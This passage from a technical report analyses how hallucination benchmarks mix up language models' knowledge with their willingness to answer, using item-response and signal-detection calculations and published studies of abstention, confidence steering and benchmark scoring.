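| One unit more knowledge | 53% | 20% | 27% |

Accuracy rises either way, but extra willingness adds errors and extra knowledge removes them.

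Some test results depend entirely or almost entirely on one trait. The false acceptance rate in HalluLens depends only on whether the model tries to describe an invented thing, and scores on SimpleQA Verified under Epoch AI's new instructions depend almost entirely on knowledge.

### Equal knowledge, different thresholds

Suppose three models have the same knowledge of 100 questions. Each model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 50% chance on each of another 30, and a 10% chance on each of the last 30. Their confidence is perfectly calibrated, so it equals these chances. They differ only in how confident they must be before they answer. The table gives the expected results.

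| | Answers everything | Answers above 40% confidence | Answers above 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 51 | 36 |
| Incorrect | 46 | 19 | 4 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Error rate among attempts | 46% | 27% | 10% |
| Error share of non-correct responses | 100% | 39% | 6% |
| Score at L = 0 | 54 | 51 | 36 |
| Score at L = 1 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Score at L = 3 | −84 | −6 | 24 |

The models' order at L = 3 is the reverse of their order at L = 0, although they all have the same knowledge. The model that answers everything scores highest only while the penalty L is below 1/9, where its 27 extra wrong answers cancel out its 3 extra right ones. The model with the 40% threshold then scores highest until L = 1, and the most cautious model scores highest after that.

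All the hallucination rates in the table rank these models only by caution. Raising the first model's threshold would cut its error rate from 46% to 4% without adding to its knowledge. A model that adjusted its threshold to each penalty would score 54, 32 and 24, matching the best of the three models each time.

### What a one-trait fit does with abstentions

An analyst with only one trait has to count abstentions as wrong or leave them out. Both choices can distort the estimate of knowledge.

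In the example, all three language models have a θ of 0, and the questions have difficulties of about −2.2, 0 and 2.2. If the analyst knows these difficulties and counts abstentions as wrong, the one-parameter formula correctly gives an estimate of 0 for the model that answers everything, but gives −0.2 and −1.3 for the other two. The most cautious model appears to know much less because the formula has no term for willingness to answer.

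Leaving out the abstentions causes no bias here, because the same questions are hard for all three models and the difficulties already account for which ones they skip. But real models differ in which questions they can answer. Suppose instead that each model is confident about a different set of 40 questions, so that every question is equally hard on average. The analyst then sees only the percentage of attempts each model got right, which is 54%, 73% and 90%. With every difficulty set to 0, the fit estimates their knowledge at 0.2, 1.0 and 2.2, so the most cautious model appears to have the most knowledge.

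In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. The model got 63.7% right when it had to pick one of four answers. With an added option to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Its accuracy with that option is 69.1% if abstentions are excluded, but 30.0% if they count as wrong, which is less than half its accuracy when it had to answer.

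The two-step formulas fully solve this problem only if, for given traits and difficulties, a model is no more likely to attempt the questions it happens to know than the ones it doesn't. Otherwise, the estimate of θ still comes from a favourable selection of questions. The simplest remedy is to ask each question twice, once with abstention allowed and once without, so that the estimate of knowledge covers every question.

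### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can make use of such paired answers. Let H be the share of a model's would-be correct answers that it actually gives, and F the share of its would-be wrong answers that it gives. If z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

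criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) is how well the model separates what it knows from what it doesn't. A d′ of 0 means it gives wrong answers as readily as right ones. The criterion (c) is how much evidence the model needs before asserting something. A positive c indicates caution, and a negative c indicates readiness to assert.

In the example, the model with the 40% threshold gives 51 of the 54 answers that would be right and 19 of the 46 that would be wrong. Its d′ is 1.81 and its c is −0.69. The model with the 80% threshold gives 36 and 4, for a d′ of 1.79 and a c of 0.46. The sensitivities are almost equal, as they should be, and the difference in hallucination rates shows up in the criterion. (Neither quantity can be calculated for the model that answers everything, because z(1) is infinite.)

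Sensitivity is separate from knowledge. A model that knows 5 answers out of 100 can have a very high sensitivity (d′) if it gives those 5 and withholds nearly all the others. So a hallucination rate can depend on at least three quantities: knowledge, sensitivity and the criterion. In the I-CALM experiment, GPT-5 mini's choice of which answers to withhold works out to a d′ of about 1.2 and a criterion (c) of about −0.3.

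Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, suggest that a hallucination may come from a badly placed criterion or from an inability to distinguish a reasonable continuation from a justified belief. They offer this as a concept, without data. The distinction matters to developers because moving a criterion is much easier than teaching a model to recognise its own errors.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, estimated sensitivity and criterion for three small models on factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. Two of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained only to continue text and the other also trained to follow instructions. Their sensitivities on TriviaQA were close, at 1.45 and 1.39 respectively, but the instruction-trained version had a lower criterion, at −2.40 compared with −1.92. Cacioli concludes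 that instruction training mainly changed the response policy, making the model more willing to assert an answer.

The evidence for this is mixed. The AUC, which doesn't assume normal distributions, fell from 0.84 in the base model to 0.77 in the instruction-trained one, so the training may have reduced sensitivity as well. The main experiment also didn't reward the models for abstaining or tell them to, so the criterion describes their confidence scores rather than decisions to withhold an answer. When Cacioli prompted the two instruction-trained models to be conservative, they declined 8% to 11% of the questions, but their sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25, so asking for caution may reduce sensitivity as well as move the criterion.

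### Two models with the same number of matches

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, asked 25 models for short overviews of people, businesses, paintings and other things drawn at random from Wikidata. Each request also named three facts to include. Software compared the response with a description of the subject and classified it as a match, a hallucination or an abstention. It then checked the three facts in each response that matched. Two small models matched equally often:

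| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the subject | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Hallucinated | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Abstained | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of attempts | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Facts wrong or missing in matched responses | 52.5% | 51.7% |

Robertson and colleagues infer from the equal match rates that the models have equally broad knowledge. But Llama got its matches from far fewer attempts. Unless Llama would have failed on every subject it declined, it recognises more subjects than Gemma. If it would have matched a tenth of the subjects it declined, its total match rate would be about 42%.

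Willingness to answer probably still explains most of the gap in hallucination rates. On the same assumption, if Llama answered every question, its hallucination rate would rise to about 58%, almost the same as Gemma's.

The benchmark's main score gives up to three points for correct facts and one for abstaining. Llama scores 28.9% and Gemma 19.5%. Without the points for abstaining, they would score about 18% and 19%, so those points account for Llama's entire lead. The software also sorts responses by similarity of meaning and wording, and it agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time.

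### Does confidence drive abstention?

The two-step model says how often a model abstains but not what makes it abstain on a particular question. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the cause is the model's own confidence. They measured GPT-4o's confidence in its chosen answer when it had to answer, then used it to predict which questions the model would decline when it had the choice:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × question difficulty)

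This adds the language model's confidence on each question to the first step of the two-trait model, so it accounts for language models' tendency to attempt questions they know the answer to. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. A ten-point increase in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty, the availability of relevant information or the wording of the question.

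To test for causation, they changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it answered 500 of the same 1,000 questions, adding a pattern associated with high confidence in some runs and subtracting it in others. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

| | Abstained | Accuracy on attempts | Correct | Incorrect | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest low-confidence setting | 66.5% | 59.2% | 20% | 14% | 6 |
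| Strongest high-confidence setting | 7.0% | 53.7% | 50% | 43% | 7 |

The error rate tripled, but the net score hardly changed. If a test reported only the error rate, the same weights would look like two very different models.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. That split is less certain than the effect. They built the pattern by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to the abstention option with questions on which it preferred one only slightly, so the pattern may partly encode a preference for answering. Their measure of the confidence shift also includes the probability of choosing to abstain, which is very close to the outcome they want to explain.

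They also told the models what confidence threshold to use, from 0% to 100%. The stated threshold, the model's confidence and the prompt's wording all affected abstention. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced complete abstention at 100%. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions when given the option. The findings therefore apply to models and prompts that readily produce abstentions.

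GPT-4o also made limited use of its confidence when deciding whether to answer. Assuming its answers would have been the same in both rounds, it gave 47% of its right answers and 37% of its wrong ones, for a d′ of only about 0.3. Its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUC of 0.90, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8. The prompt may have contributed to this gap by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. A model can therefore have confidence scores that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones well and still abstain on many questions it would have answered correctly.

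### Is willingness the same on every test?

A willingness trait explains more if a model that is cautious on one test is also cautious on others. The best evidence on this comes from decisions about whether to act, not from hallucination tests. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether using a tool would be wise in a particular situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a rule to compute the right answer and how far the tool would bring the situation towards normal. From each model's answers, they estimated its sensitivity to this evidence and its criterion for saying yes.

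A model's sensitivity predicted its sensitivity on three of four outside tests of when to act, but its criterion was a poor predictor of its criterion on those tests. Across 18 models, the correlation between criteria was −0.01 on When2Call, a test of when to use software tools. It was also near zero on two other tests, and the 0.51 correlation on the fourth depended on three models. On yes-or-no questions, the criterion also partly reflects a preference for one of the two words. When the researchers reversed the questions so that "no" meant "act", the apparent caution of four of 16 models turned out to be mostly a preference for saying no.

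However, changing a model's criterion on one test did affect others. Dong and colleagues trained four models to be readier to act on the tool questions, and this also made them readier to act on six other benchmarks. The shift appeared in all 23 model-benchmark comparisons, with sensitivity largely unchanged. A model's starting level of caution may therefore be specific to the test even though a change in caution carries over to other tests. An item-response model of hallucination could allow for this by giving each model a general willingness to answer plus an adjustment for each type of test. The size of the adjustments would show how far willingness can be treated as one trait.

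A new version of a model can change in sensitivity (how well it tells when to act), in readiness to act, or in both. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when AI agents should decline to act, found little difference in sensitivity between two generations of DeepSeek (1.27 and 1.32), but the newer one was clearly readier to act, with a shift in the criterion of 0.27 (interval 0.14 to 0.41). GPT-5.5 was both readier to act than GPT-5.4 and better at telling when it should (sensitivity of 1.78 against 1.37). The rate of unwarranted action could rise in either case, so the rate alone would not show whether the model's judgement had improved.

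### Adding model size

Knowledge and willingness could also be related because both depend on a model's size. The structured capabilities model proposed by Kearns is one way to take size into account, although its author developed it for benchmarks without abstentions. It combines two earlier methods. Latent factor models explain benchmark scores by a few unobserved capabilities plus measurement error, but ignore size. Observational scaling laws relate scores to size through a few summary capabilities, but make no allowance for measurement error when they extract these from the scores. In the combined version, size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores:

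capability = w × log(number of parameters) + residual

benchmark score = weighted sum of capabilities + error

Kearns fitted this, with five capabilities, to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. Kearns first transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits of 0% and 100%.

On the transformed scores, the structured model reproduced the correlations between benchmarks slightly less well than ordinary factor models did (a comparative fit index of 0.978 against 0.984, where 1 is perfect). It did better on AIC and BIC, two measures that weigh fit against the number of parameters.

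Kearns added a size term partly to remove a dominant factor that seemed to reflect size. In the ordinary model with untransformed scores, a single factor explained 72% of the shared variation. In the structured model, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. The transformation, not the size term, seems to have broken up the dominant factor, because the ordinary model gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, once Kearns transformed the scores.

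Kearns compared the structured model with scaling laws by holding out one set of questions at a time and predicting the strongest 20% of scores on it from the weaker 80%. The mean squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model predicted better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the average improvement came from one set, which asks at what time of day a person could have done something, given their other activities.

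All the questions were multiple choice, and the option the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer, so no model could abstain. To apply the idea to hallucination, a researcher could let knowledge (θ) and willingness to answer (ω) each depend on model size, with a separate weight for each. A large weight for knowledge and a small one for willingness would fit the pattern in AA-Omniscience, where larger open-weight models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

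### A precedent from planning

A search of arXiv found no study that jointly estimates knowledge and willingness to answer from the results of a hallucination test. The closest precedent, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), fits item-response models to results on 1,040 planning problems of eight types. It tests 11 language models from three families, most of them under several prompting conditions, and compares versions of the item-response model with one to four traits.

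With two traits, a model can combine them by adding, so that strength in one makes up for weakness in the other, or by multiplying:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

This has the same form as the chance of a correct answer in the two-step model, where no amount of knowledge helps if the model declines the question. Huang and colleagues checked each version on hidden answers:

| Version | Prediction loss on hidden answers (lower is better) | Hidden answers predicted correctly |
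|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.357 | 84.7% |
| Two traits, added | 0.353 | 84.7% |
| Two traits, multiplied | 0.325 | 86.1% |
| Four traits, multiplied | 0.319 | 86.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the second multiplied trait. Huang and colleagues also cite the BIC in favour of two traits, but this support is weak, and the predictions on hidden answers are better evidence. The BIC penalises each parameter more as the sample grows, and their published figures imply a sample size of nine. With ten or more, the same calculation would favour one trait.

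They interpret one trait as the ability to work out what an action does, and the other as the ability to work out which situations are reachable. To test this, they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable situations, which raised its accuracy on one type of problem from 57% to 70%. In the fitted model, this raised the second ability and had no clear effect on the first. A similar experiment on hallucination would check whether an instruction to be careful changes ω but not θ, and whether training on new facts changes θ but not ω.

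Hallucination data have one advantage over planning data, because an abstention shows directly that the model stopped before answering. When a plan is wrong, researchers have to infer statistically which ability was lacking. Knowledge and willingness to answer may also be correlated. The *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) estimates a similar correlation, between one trait for a language model's accuracy and another for the length of its reasoning. The same method could show whether models that know more are also more willing to answer.

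### Few independent models

The two-trait model is hard to fit mainly because there are too few language models to test. A school exam may have many thousands of candidates, whereas most of the hallucination tests above cover between 10 and 90 language models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking the same model again reduces noise but doesn't add an independent respondent. The difficulties b and r of each question therefore remain uncertain however often the tester repeats it. The two-trait model increases this uncertainty because it has twice as many difficulties to estimate, and the questions that most language models decline provide very little information about b.

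A large collection of models may contain few independent ones. An earlier study that Kearns reviews began with 3,862 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. Models from one family often share training data and methods, so they may also share gaps in knowledge and tendencies to abstain. Huang and colleagues also count one model under different prompting conditions as several respondents, which makes their sample look larger than it is.

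Questions can depend on one another too. A model trained on a good list of founding dates could correctly answer most of the original SimpleQA's questions about Colombian municipalities. Treating those answers as independent evidence would make the estimate of its general knowledge look too precise. Takayama and Shimizu note that their standard errors allow for dependence within one model's answers or within one question, but not between related models or related questions.

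Prompts can also change a single model's willingness to answer, so an estimate of ω applies only to the instructions the tester used. Pooling results from tests with different instructions would mix differences between models with differences between prompts.

Signal detection does not require a large group of models, because it uses only one model's answers. A tester who asks each question with and without the option to abstain can calculate that model's accuracy, d′ and c from a few hundred questions. These figures would still depend on the choice of questions and prompt, but a tester could compare two models on all three by giving both the same test.
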